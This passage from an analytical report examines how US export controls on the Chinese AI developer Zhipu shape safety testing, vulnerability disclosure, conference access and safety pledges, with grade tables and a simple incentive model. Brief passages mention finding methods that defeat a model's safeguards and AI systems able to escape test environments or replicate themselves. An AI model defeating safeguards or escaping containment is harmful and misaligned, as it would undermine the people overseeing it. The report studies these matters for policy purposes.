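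There is more doubt about what the answers contain. If a model with access to confidential engineering documents repeated them to a Zhipu employee, its operator would have released technology just as if an engineer had emailed the documents. An interface that let a safety researcher inspect a model's weights or the code around it would raise the same concern, since it could reveal much more than a chatbot does. A developer could also refuse access under its own terms of service, but the Entity List would not require that refusal.

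An American institute faces more legal risk when it tests a closed model that Zhipu runs on its own servers, because it has to send its questions to Zhipu. If the test includes unpublished controlled technology, the institute may need a licence, even though it sees itself as receiving information. It can avoid this by using public questions.

#### Testing the developer's open weights

An American laboratory does not need an Entity List licence to download Zhipu's open weights and test them on its own computers, because BIS does not control imports and the laboratory sends nothing to Zhipu.

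The publication rule still matters because items in the United States are generally subject to the EAR wherever they came from. A Chinese model on an American computer could therefore, in principle, come under the rules if someone wanted to export it again. Weights that anyone can download and pass on are published, so they are not subject to the EAR. If a developer's terms limit redistribution, lawyers could disagree about whether its model counts as published. That would matter to a laboratory sending copies abroad, but not to one that only ran tests in the United States.

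Reporting the results can be riskier than obtaining them. If the laboratory finds a method that reliably defeats Zhipu's safeguards, it can publish the finding without an Entity List licence. It could also warn Zhipu before publication if the finding came from fundamental research and the laboratory remained free to publish it. But if the laboratory wants to keep the method secret permanently because it is dangerous, a private report to Zhipu might count as a release of technology. The law would then make private disclosure harder than publication, even though private disclosure is often the safer way to deal with a vulnerability.

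Lawyers could argue that a bare warning is not technology. A message such as "Your model gives detailed help with this kind of attack" would alert Zhipu to a problem without explaining how to build or repair anything. Working exploit code or a method for retraining the model is more likely to require a licence.

#### Hosting staff at a closed workshop

Inviting Zhipu's staff to a workshop doesn't require an export licence, but releasing controlled technology to them there does. The publication rule exempts technology distributed at meetings "generally accessible to the interested public", but a closed workshop for a dozen selected engineers would probably not qualify.

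A meeting held in the United States can also require a licence, because BIS treats giving technology or source code to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, such a release does not always need a licence, for example when the technology is EAR99. But Zhipu's entry covers EAR99 items too, and its licence requirements also apply to its employees. A presentation that an American engineer could give to an ordinary Chinese visitor without a licence might therefore need one if a Zhipu employee were in the audience.

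The organisers can reduce the risk by limiting the meeting to published work, results that speakers are free to publish, and policy questions that involve no technology. They could also post the slides online beforehand. Lawyers may disagree about how much supervision lunch conversations need, and about whether a workshop with open applications but few places counts as open.

According to Harvard's *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* (2025), the university generally does not check attendees at events held solely in person on its US campus unless the content is export-controlled. It usually does check attendees at online events and events abroad, unless the event is free, open to the public and requires no more than a name and email address to watch. Harvard would therefore scrutinize a closed workshop in Singapore more than the same workshop in Massachusetts, even if every slide were public.

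All five examples assume an American sender. A British institute has more freedom to share, because software it wrote itself in London is not automatically subject to the EAR, but it would still have to check for American content. Under BIS rules, most foreign-made software and technology going to China becomes subject to the EAR when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value. Some sensitive products have a lower threshold or none. American-origin test code remains subject to the EAR in London unless an exclusion applies, so the institute could lose much of this freedom if it built the test suite jointly with Americans.

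### NeurIPS repeats the mistake in 2026

Seven years after the IEEE dispute, another scientific body refused more than the law required. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main places where AI researchers publish. In a handbook for its 2026 meeting, released on 23 March, the California-based foundation that runs it said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026).

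NeurIPS linked the policy to a US government database that, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, included organisations on the Entity List. The policy would therefore have covered Zhipu. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected. Caixin Global's summary instead said the restriction applied to the Treasury's harsher Specially Designated Nationals list.

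NeurIPS's explanation supports the broader account. NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged on its website that the linked tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, corrected the link and rewrote the policy. It said the new policy was consistent with those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, another large professional society.

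The Chinese response was quick. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026) and announced a boycott. NeurIPS responded on X the same day (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026). The protests clearly brought attention to the policy, but the boycott may not have been what changed the organisers' minds, since both announcements came on the same day and researchers were already complaining online.

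Three weeks after the reversal, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the Chinese association still would not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. One researcher at a Chinese university said he was unsure whether to submit. His co-authors worked in different places and for different employers, so they faced different pressures.

The NeurIPS case is harder to excuse than IEEE's. IEEE acted days after a major listing and asked the government what the law required. By 2026 NeurIPS had IEEE's published guidance and had previously accepted such papers itself, yet one overly broad link led to much the same ban. Legal clarification evidently does not keep institutions from repeating the mistake if someone checks names against the wrong list.

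### Refusals that nobody protests

IEEE and NeurIPS published rules that affected many scientists, who objected. An institution that quietly declines a visit from one Chinese engineer faces no such pressure. The engineer may never learn whether the refusal was due to the law, a lawyer's advice or an administrator's lack of time.

Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, discusses visits, guest lectures, joint research and gifts involving listed organisations in its *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*. Staff first check whether an activity needs an export licence. Even if an activity passes this legal review, divisional leaders must weigh other risks before approving any exception to the laboratory's "general practice of declining these activities".

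That is over-compliance if the Entity List is the only standard. Berkeley Lab has other reasons for caution, including political and reputational risk, the cost of managing difficult projects, and the need to protect federal research funding. The lab also tells its reviewers to consider the risk of not engaging. This policy may be sensible for a national laboratory, but it shows that a listing affects contact well beyond the exports that the listing controls.

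Harvard gives researchers a discouraging answer too. It says "Perhaps" to the question of whether they can join research projects with listed universities, and adds that many such projects "will be prohibited or restricted". BIS starts its answer to nearly the same question with the exclusion for fundamental research, which covers much of what universities do. Harvard does not contradict BIS, since projects can involve restricted inputs, but a professor who read only Harvard's answer might give up on lawful research.

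BIS itself encourages some of this behaviour. It confirms that American companies can deal with listed organisations, but says that "transactions of any nature" with them carry a red flag, its term for a sign that extra checks are needed. Compliance officers may expose their institution to prosecution if they approve an illegal transfer, but they usually face no penalty for refusing a legal meeting, and the people who lose from the refusal may work elsewhere. Institutions will therefore probably turn down some useful safety exchanges even when their lawyers understand the rules.

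It is much harder to establish how much research is lost this way. Berkeley Lab's guidance gives no count of the visits or projects it has declined, and the IEEE and NeurIPS disputes ended too quickly to show a lasting effect on joint papers. A fall in joint publications after a listing would not reliably measure the loss either, because political tension, visa problems and Chinese policy could all reduce collaboration at the same time. A convincing study would compare listed Chinese institutions with similar unlisted ones before and after the listing, and separate work that needed controlled equipment or data from work that anyone could legally have continued.

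## Zhipu after the listing: its safety promises and its Western contacts

A rough version of that comparison is possible for Zhipu. It made its main safety promises before BIS listed it, and unlisted Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek have since faced many of the same political pressures. If Zhipu and DeepSeek changed in the same way, the listing is probably not the cause.

Much of the evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and its earlier editions. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI developers on their safety practices and publishes their answers to its questionnaire. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, answered the 2026 questionnaire.

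### The framework due in February 2025

At the Seoul summit, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. It had not done so by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. Asked about its progress, the company chose the multiple-choice answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The "yet" was part of the preset wording, so it is not evidence that a framework is coming.

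The listing is a weak explanation for this. It took effect only weeks before the deadline and might have disrupted a document that was nearly ready, but it can't explain the sixteen months that followed. Zhipu also doesn't need American goods or a US licence to publish a framework.

Mistral, a French developer that is not on the Entity List, also signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, according to the institute. The other five signatories in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published theirs. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, had not published frameworks either. A missing framework is common among the Chinese developers in the index, whether or not they are on the Entity List or signed the commitments.

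Chinese business habits may explain part of the pattern. The Future of Life Institute cautioned in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* that it graded companies on norms such as self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulates advanced AI, so companies there rely less on their own rules.

That excuse is only partly convincing. The Chinese rules that the Future of Life Institute describes in its 2026 edition require providers to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report to the authorities. They do not deal directly with catastrophic risks, which are the subject of the Seoul commitments. Zhipu also knew China's regulations and business culture when it signed.

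The listing could still have weakened Zhipu's motive to publish a framework. A published framework gives critics a standard to hold the company to, and executives may see little reason to accept that burden for the sake of governments that treat them as a military supplier. Zhipu did not give this reason in the questionnaire. It came closest to an explanation in its answer about a different document, its plan for keeping very advanced AI under control. Zhipu said it had a plan but kept it internal because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained.

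### Zhipu's other Seoul promises

The framework was the easiest promise for outsiders to check. Zhipu's answers to the Future of Life Institute give a partial picture of its other promises, but the answers are self-reported and outsiders cannot confirm most of them.

Zhipu said it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its latest flagship model for dangerous capabilities before release. The other four companies that answered the questionnaire had all commissioned such tests. US export rules might make an American tester hesitate to work with Zhipu, but the question covered independent organisations anywhere, including Chinese ones that Zhipu could have hired.

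Zhipu's own testing is harder to judge. The institute asked whether companies had retrained their models to excel at dangerous tasks, to see how much harm the models could do if misused. Such tests are especially useful for a developer that releases open weights, because anyone can download and retrain its models. Zhipu said it had done these tests in one area, covering deceptive behaviour and a model's ability to act autonomously. It did not report any for biological, chemical or cyber risks.

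However, the institute assessed Zhipu's GLM-5 and found no mention in the company's public documents on the model of tests for manipulation or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Either Zhipu ran some tests without publishing them or it interpreted the question generously. A published framework with test results would show which explanation is correct.

Zhipu reported doing more to prepare for emergencies. It said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also claimed to have held a live drill, written a formal emergency plan with a named commander, and set up a 24-hour channel to the relevant government agencies. Its "Safety Center" had more than ten technical staff working on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

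Zhipu also said it had a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if testing showed a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. This fits the Seoul promise to share more detailed information with trusted actors such as a company's home government. But Zhipu has not published any thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell what would trigger a report or whether any model has come close.

If these answers are accurate, Zhipu kept some of its Seoul commitments privately, within China, and neglected those meant for foreign readers. A blacklisted company might be expected to withdraw in this way, but the answers don't show that Zhipu did, because they describe its practices in 2026 and include no comparable account of 2024, when it may have been just as private.

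### What the index grades show

The AI Safety Index covers six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing. Independent reviewers read public documents and the companies' questionnaire answers, then give a letter grade in each area. The institute averages their assessments into a score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

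The table shows the Chinese developers' overall results since the listing, including those in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Edition | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | F (0.62) | F (0.37) | Not assessed |
| Winter 2025 | D (1.12) | D (1.02) | D- (0.98) |
| Summer 2026 | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) |

Zhipu's score almost doubled in the second half of 2025 and then lost about half of that gain. The score of DeepSeek, which was not on the Entity List, rose and fell at the same times and by more, so it would be a mistake to attribute either change in Zhipu's score to the listing.

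Some of the movement probably reflects changes in the index. The institute used 33 indicators in summer 2025 and 37 a year later. Only four of the six reviewers from summer 2025 were on the seven-member 2026 panel, which also included Yi Zeng, the head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Zhipu's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D- between the two 2025 editions, although it had not published such a framework.

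All three editions also came out after the listing, so they don't allow a comparison of Zhipu's practices before and after it. The institute's first index, from 2024, did cover Zhipu, as United Nations University notes. But the institute revised its indicators for the next edition, so a change in Zhipu's grade could reflect the new indicators, its conduct or both.

Signing the Seoul commitments earned a company little credit if it had no safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers in 2026 raised the grades of companies that had signed relevant commitments, but one reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu, which had signed at Seoul, received a D- for safety frameworks, the same grade as Alibaba, which had not signed. Mistral had also signed and received an F. Reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated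 safety teams.

In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute told Zhipu to publish the framework "promised at the AI Summit in Seoul". A year later it gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek identical advice to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. In its main recommendations, the institute no longer distinguished Zhipu from the other two, although only Zhipu had broken a specific promise.

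The accusation behind the listing doesn't seem to have hurt Zhipu's grade much either. The institute added an indicator on military use in 2026 and recorded US allegations that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba support the Chinese army, which Zhipu and Alibaba deny. Reviewers explicitly discussed military work only in Anthropic's case. Zhipu's best grade was a C- for current harms, the area that includes military use.

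### Pledges, documents and meetings since January 2025

Zhipu has partly kept the promise it made when BIS listed it, to stay active in global AI.

In October 2025, nine months after the listing, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but the institute found no signatures from those companies' leaders, and none from anyone at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

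Zhang was therefore still willing to join a Western safety appeal after Washington blacklisted his company. Like the red lines he signed in Beijing in 2024, the statement did not commit Zhipu to any specific measures. Supporting a general ban on superintelligence is also easier than publishing the point at which a company would stop developing a profitable model. The institute observed that Zhipu's corporate communications do not discuss extreme risks, although Zhang and chief scientist Tang Jie have acknowledged the need to prepare for them.

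Zhipu has been less forthcoming about formal commitments abroad. The institute found no public stance from it on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law. It also did not submit a report under the G7's transparency scheme for AI developers. Both were also true of DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the institute noted that none of the three is based in a G7 country.

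The questionnaire is the clearest example of a document exchange after the listing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of the nine companies completed it in 2026, and that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not respond. So Zhipu was the only Chinese company that answered.

When the Future of Life Institute asked about whistleblowing, Zhipu selected "No changes since last year", so it had probably answered the survey before. In the winter 2025 edition, the institute also reported that Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies replied to that edition's survey.

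These replies are some evidence that a listed company can stay in touch with Western evaluators. Zhipu may also have replied to get a better grade, since the index gives credit for completing the questionnaire and for endorsing the superintelligence statement. If so, the incentive was weak, because Alibaba did neither and received the same D for information sharing. However, the institute described Zhipu as more transparent overall than its Chinese peers.

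Meetings are a poorer measure of change. The clearest record of Zhipu meeting Western safety researchers before the listing is of a single dialogue in Beijing in March 2024. A company may go a year or two between such events because of a busy schedule, a missed invitation or lack of interest. Even a complete list of Zhipu's later appearances would be little evidence of the listing's effect unless it also included who had invited the company and why it accepted or declined.

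Zhipu has kept commercial ties in the West. It offers its models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In September 2026 it also announced an option under which it would not store customers' inputs or its models' outputs after processing a request (*Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy*, China Daily, 2026). Neither is safety engagement as defined here, but a company that wants foreign customers has a reason to care about its reputation abroad even without the US government's approval.

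### Testing Zhipu's models without Zhipu

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, included Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in a comparison of cyber capabilities in July 2026. The model's weights are open, so the comparison is not evidence that British officials had contact with Zhipu.

Such tests do not replace cooperation. An outside laboratory can measure what a released model does, and can retrain it to look for hidden abilities, but only once the weights are public. By then, Zhipu can no longer recall every copy if the results are alarming. A tester given access before release could recommend a delay or stronger safeguards.

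The same limit applies to open models from unlisted developers. The listing matters only afterwards, if an American tester wants to share unpublished methods or tools with Zhipu.

### Other reasons for Western caution

A Western laboratory may avoid Zhipu for a reason unrelated to the Entity List, such as concern about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, VOA reported. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied that improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

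Accusations like these make private safety work harder. If Anthropic believes Zhipu is copying its models, it has good reason to withhold detailed test results or access to unreleased systems, even where sharing them is legal. Anthropic also accused Moonshot, which is not on the Entity List, so a company could lose Anthropic's trust without being listed. But the accusations came too late to explain why Zhipu had not published a framework by June.

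Western companies had other reasons for caution before that. OpenAI published a report on Zhipu in 2025, and some Western laboratories' own rules bar Chinese users from their products. These rules can reduce contact between engineers even without a decision by BIS.

#### The November 2026 limits on overseas computing

BIS added to the pressure on 19 November 2026 by restricting the advanced computing that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

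BIS measures this by adding up the processing performance of the chips involved, and the requirement applies when the total exceeds 12 million on its scale. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work across several linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already abroad if someone transfers them or changes their use to serve such customers above the threshold.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue. BIS will review those requests case by case, according to VOA. The rule applies according to where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it covers unlisted Chinese developers as well as Zhipu.

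Unlisted companies may suffer even more than Zhipu. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. The listing gave Zhipu another reason to prepare to work without American technology, but DeepSeek made similar preparations without being listed.

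The rule may already be affecting Zhipu's products. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported on 26 November that GLM-5.5 was behind schedule and that the new limits could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing. A shortage of computing power could also affect safety work, since thorough testing requires it and a company hurrying to finish its next model may be reluctant to spare any.

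#### China's proposed export controls

Chinese rules could also restrict what Zhipu shares with foreign testers. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains that an advanced model would need a licence if it met any of several criteria, such as having at least two trillion parameters or ranking in the top ten on a recognised leaderboard. The controls would cover its weights, source code and architecture.

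The draft would ban exports of some technologies unless they were already public. These include AI systems that are highly successful at writing and running malicious code, escaping isolated test environments or replicating themselves. Safety researchers particularly want to examine models with such abilities before release, but under the draft a Chinese developer could not privately send one abroad for that purpose.

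Less sensitive work would continue more easily. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through websites, apps and online services without a Chinese licence, according to The Straits Times. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source releases would get streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. Colville expects most open releases to continue and thinks Beijing mainly wants to monitor them, but says officials could later use the system to delay or block a release. The draft also mentions international research and AI standard-setting, where foreign and Chinese safety researchers might work together.

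These controls would apply to Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as Zhipu. They were still a proposal in October 2026, although companies already had to register exports of these technologies. They cannot explain what Zhipu did or failed to do in 2025. But if its private exchanges with foreign testers decline from 2027, Beijing's licensing system will be as plausible a cause as the Entity List.

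## MiniMax, 01.AI and the firms that stayed out: reasons to sign a safety pledge

On 7 February 2025, 22 days after Zhipu's listing took effect, the British government added two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the Seoul signatories. This suggests that the listing had not scared other Chinese developers away from international pledges, since such an effect should have made them hard to recruit in the weeks just after it. MLex (2025) reported that two American companies, Nvidia and Magic AI, joined in the same update.

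MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters and models that handle several kinds of media. 01.AI, founded by the former Google and Microsoft executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. MiniMax is in the same business as Zhipu and, like Zhipu, is backed by Alibaba and Tencent, so it had about as much reason as any company in China to take Zhipu's addition to the Entity List as a warning.

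It is unclear when the two companies decided to sign. The UK government dates its update but not the agreements behind it, and its technology ministry did not respond to MLex's requests for comment. The update added all four names at once, three days before the Paris summit, so officials may have collected the agreements gradually. The drafters had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and both MiniMax and 01.AI signed a similar domestic pledge in December 2024, so the two could easily have agreed before BIS listed Zhipu.

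In that case, the additions show only that the listing did not lead the two companies to withdraw within three weeks. This is weaker evidence than a new decision would be, because backing out of an agreement with a foreign government is awkward. But it rules out the strongest form of the claim, that no Chinese developer would let its name appear beside Zhipu's after January 2025.

No company from any country signed in the next ten months. In a December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 16 original signatories and the four added in February. The lack of new Chinese signatories is therefore weak evidence that Zhipu's listing deterred other Chinese firms.

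### What the new signatories published

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, so MiniMax and 01.AI had three days to publish theirs. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories without a framework: MiniMax, 01.AI, Zhipu, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. By December, according to METR, only Nvidia of the seven had published one.

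On METR's list, 12 of the 17 non-Chinese signatories had published frameworks, and none of the three Chinese ones had. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count among the 12. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) likewise found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Zhipu's framework as published, which conflicts with METR's list and with Zhipu's own answer to the institute the following year.

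MiniMax publishes documents for foreign readers when a law requires them. Its *Terms & Policy* page links to a summary of the data used to train its M3 model and cites the article of the EU's AI Act that requires the summary. The Irish research group AIAL reviewed the summary in August 2026. Its review, *Minimax M3* (2026), gave transparency scores of about 87 for the document itself and 64 for the general information in it. By contrast, the AI Agent Index's entry for the company's agent product, *MiniMax Agent*, lists "None found" under safety framework.

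A training-data summary is much easier to write than an account of when a company would stop developing a model. Still, MiniMax evidently isn't generally reluctant to disclose information abroad. The EU rule affects its access to a large market, while nobody penalises a company for breaking the Seoul commitments.

A minimal framework would not have been hard to write either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among the 12 would score 54 percent, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18 percent. MiniMax or 01.AI could have reached the median without revealing much.

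The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory never signed at Seoul but has published more than the three Chinese laboratories that did. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI released a framework for managing severe risks, and the two also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the laboratory, presents version 1.5 of the risk assessment. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how seriously Chinese developers take severe risks.

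### Seventeen signatures at home

On 24 December 2024, three weeks before BIS listed Zhipu, 17 companies endorsed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, launched by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the alliance is a close partner of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry.

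The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and the state-owned operator China Mobile. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, also signed. The English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu and 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything. The other 14 companies signed only the domestic pledge.

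Singer found the wording of the two pledges similar and sometimes identical, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, tell the public about the models' limitations and do safety research. The Chinese companies promise more on the security of training data and infrastructure. They also promise safety measures for open-source releases, which matters because many leading Chinese models are open.

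The Chinese pledge has no thresholds. Companies agree to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which they could treat as thresholds, but they do not have to say when a risk would become intolerable or promise to halt development at that point. The pledge asks for tests of a model's reasoning and its performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, but does not mention weapons. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

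The Chinese pledge is stricter than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because CAICT checks on the signatories. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references.

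CAICT and several partners released a revised version in Shanghai in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that describes itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The text, republished by the Chinese security site Secrss (2025), adds a seventh commitment, to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and exchange experience in identifying and reducing risks. It also adds a promise to guard against the misuse of advanced AI in high-risk settings. Under the 2024 version, companies were to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, but the new one omits that phrase.

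The revised pledge still has no thresholds, even though the founding document of the association that issued it, as quoted by AI Frontiers, calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The association's members apparently support thresholds as an international goal but did not include them in a pledge for Chinese companies.

AI Frontiers also reported that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. DeepSeek may not have refused to sign. The July text presents the pledge as an initiative of the association's members and lists no companies, and CAICT said the next step was to work with the signatory companies on implementation.

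#### Why a company might prefer the domestic pledge

Singer argues that a policy idea lasts longer in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots. In 2023, Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first summit in the series. A domestic pledge lets a company make much the same promises in a form that officials already accept.

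Companies may also sign to stay close to future regulation. Working groups of the same industry alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that, according to Singer, became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A member company could anticipate such rules and perhaps influence them. Domestic pledges also predate the Seoul summit. New America's *Translation* (2019) describes a "joint pledge" on self-discipline that the alliance drafted in May 2019.

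Neither motive is related to US export controls. The December pledge came before Zhipu's listing, so it can't have been a reaction to the listing. Huawei signed after more than five years on the Entity List, so being listed does not stop a company from making safety promises at home.

A domestic pledge can also be aimed partly at foreigners. The English version of the July text describes self-discipline as a foundation for gaining the trust of "the international community", while the same sentence in the Chinese version refers only to the trust of society.

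### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 brought no Chinese signatures on the Seoul commitments beyond those of MiniMax and 01.AI. The Chinese government was more visible than at earlier summits, sending a vice premier as Xi Jinping's special representative and signing the final statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign. Concordia AI thought the summit failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those of Bletchley and Seoul, so companies may have had less reason to make a new safety pledge there.

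The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did produce a company pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Hindustan Times' *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers as signatories, and no Chinese company. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) lists the same nine companies but adds "among others", so the published list may be incomplete.

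Even if no Chinese company signed, the Entity List is an unlikely reason. The signatories promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. They promised nothing about severe risks, so a company that stayed away was not refusing a safety pledge like the one made in Seoul. Chinese executives also had plenty of other reasons to stay at home. Time reported that China was all but absent from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and described China as India's strategic adversary. Fortune (2026) reported that India used the sidelines of the summit to join Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance intended to counter Chinese AI efforts.

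### The incentive as a sum

Whether a listing discourages signatures depends on what a company expects to gain and lose by signing. Let B be the benefit of signing, such as a better reputation with foreign customers and researchers. Let C be the burden of signing, including staff time, tests and limits on what the company can release. Let L be the company's loss if BIS listed it, p1 the chance of being listed if it doesn't sign, and p2 the chance if it does.

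A company that doesn't sign has an expected loss of p1 × L. One that signs has an expected loss of p2 × L, but it also gains B and pays C. Signing is therefore worthwhile if

B − C + (p1 − p2)L > 0.

If B is 5, C is 3, L is 40 and p1 is 0.10, the result depends on how signing changes the chance of being listed. These numbers are invented, and B, C and L could be in any unit, such as millions of dollars.

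| Chance of listing after signing (p2) | Value of the change in risk, (p1 − p2)L | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +2 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.15 | −2 | 0 |

If the pledge halves the risk, signing is worth 4. If it has no effect on the risk, signing is still worth 2, because the benefit exceeds the cost. If signing raises the risk to 0.15, the company gains nothing by it, and above that it would do better to stay out.

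Fear of being listed gives a company a reason not to sign only if signing would raise the risk. If signing leaves the risk unchanged, the loss from being listed, L, has no effect on the decision, however large it is. A listing like Zhipu's could convince every Chinese developer that it was more likely to be listed too, but if both probabilities, p1 and p2, rose by the same amount, the decision about the pledge would stay the same.

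The listing could destroy a company's hope that signing would protect it. An executive who had believed that signing would cut the risk to 0.05 might revise that figure to 0.10 after seeing Zhipu listed. In the example, the total falls from 4 to 2, and the company still signs. But if the benefit were only 2, the total would drop from 1 to −1, and the company would stay out. On this account, Zhipu's listing would have discouraged companies that had little other reason to sign and had been counting on some protection.

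#### How signing could raise the risk

If p2 is higher than p1, a safety pledge makes a company more likely to end up on a blacklist. This would probably happen through disclosure, because BIS needs specific facts to list a company and a detailed safety framework provides some. For example, a developer might report that its model is good at finding flaws in software, which would interest an official looking for military uses.

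Signatories should also explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models' risks, according to AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments. To answer honestly, a Chinese developer might have to publish its dealings with Chinese state bodies. No Chinese signatory had published a framework by the end of 2025, so BIS had none to use this way.

This risk comes more from publishing a framework than from signing the pledge, which by itself reveals almost nothing. A company could therefore sign, collect most of the credit and publish nothing. Suppose this brings a benefit of 4 at a cost of 0.5 and leaves the chance of listing at 0.10. The company's net benefit is then 3.5. If it also published a framework, its net benefit would be 2 if the chance of listing stayed at 0.10, and 0 if the chance rose to 0.15.

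That matches what MiniMax and 01.AI did, but it doesn't show that fear of BIS stopped them from publishing a framework. With these numbers, not publishing is the better choice even when publishing adds no risk, because frameworks take effort and nobody punishes a signatory for not having one. Mistral didn't publish one either, and as a French company it had little reason to fear the Entity List.

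### A company that is already listed

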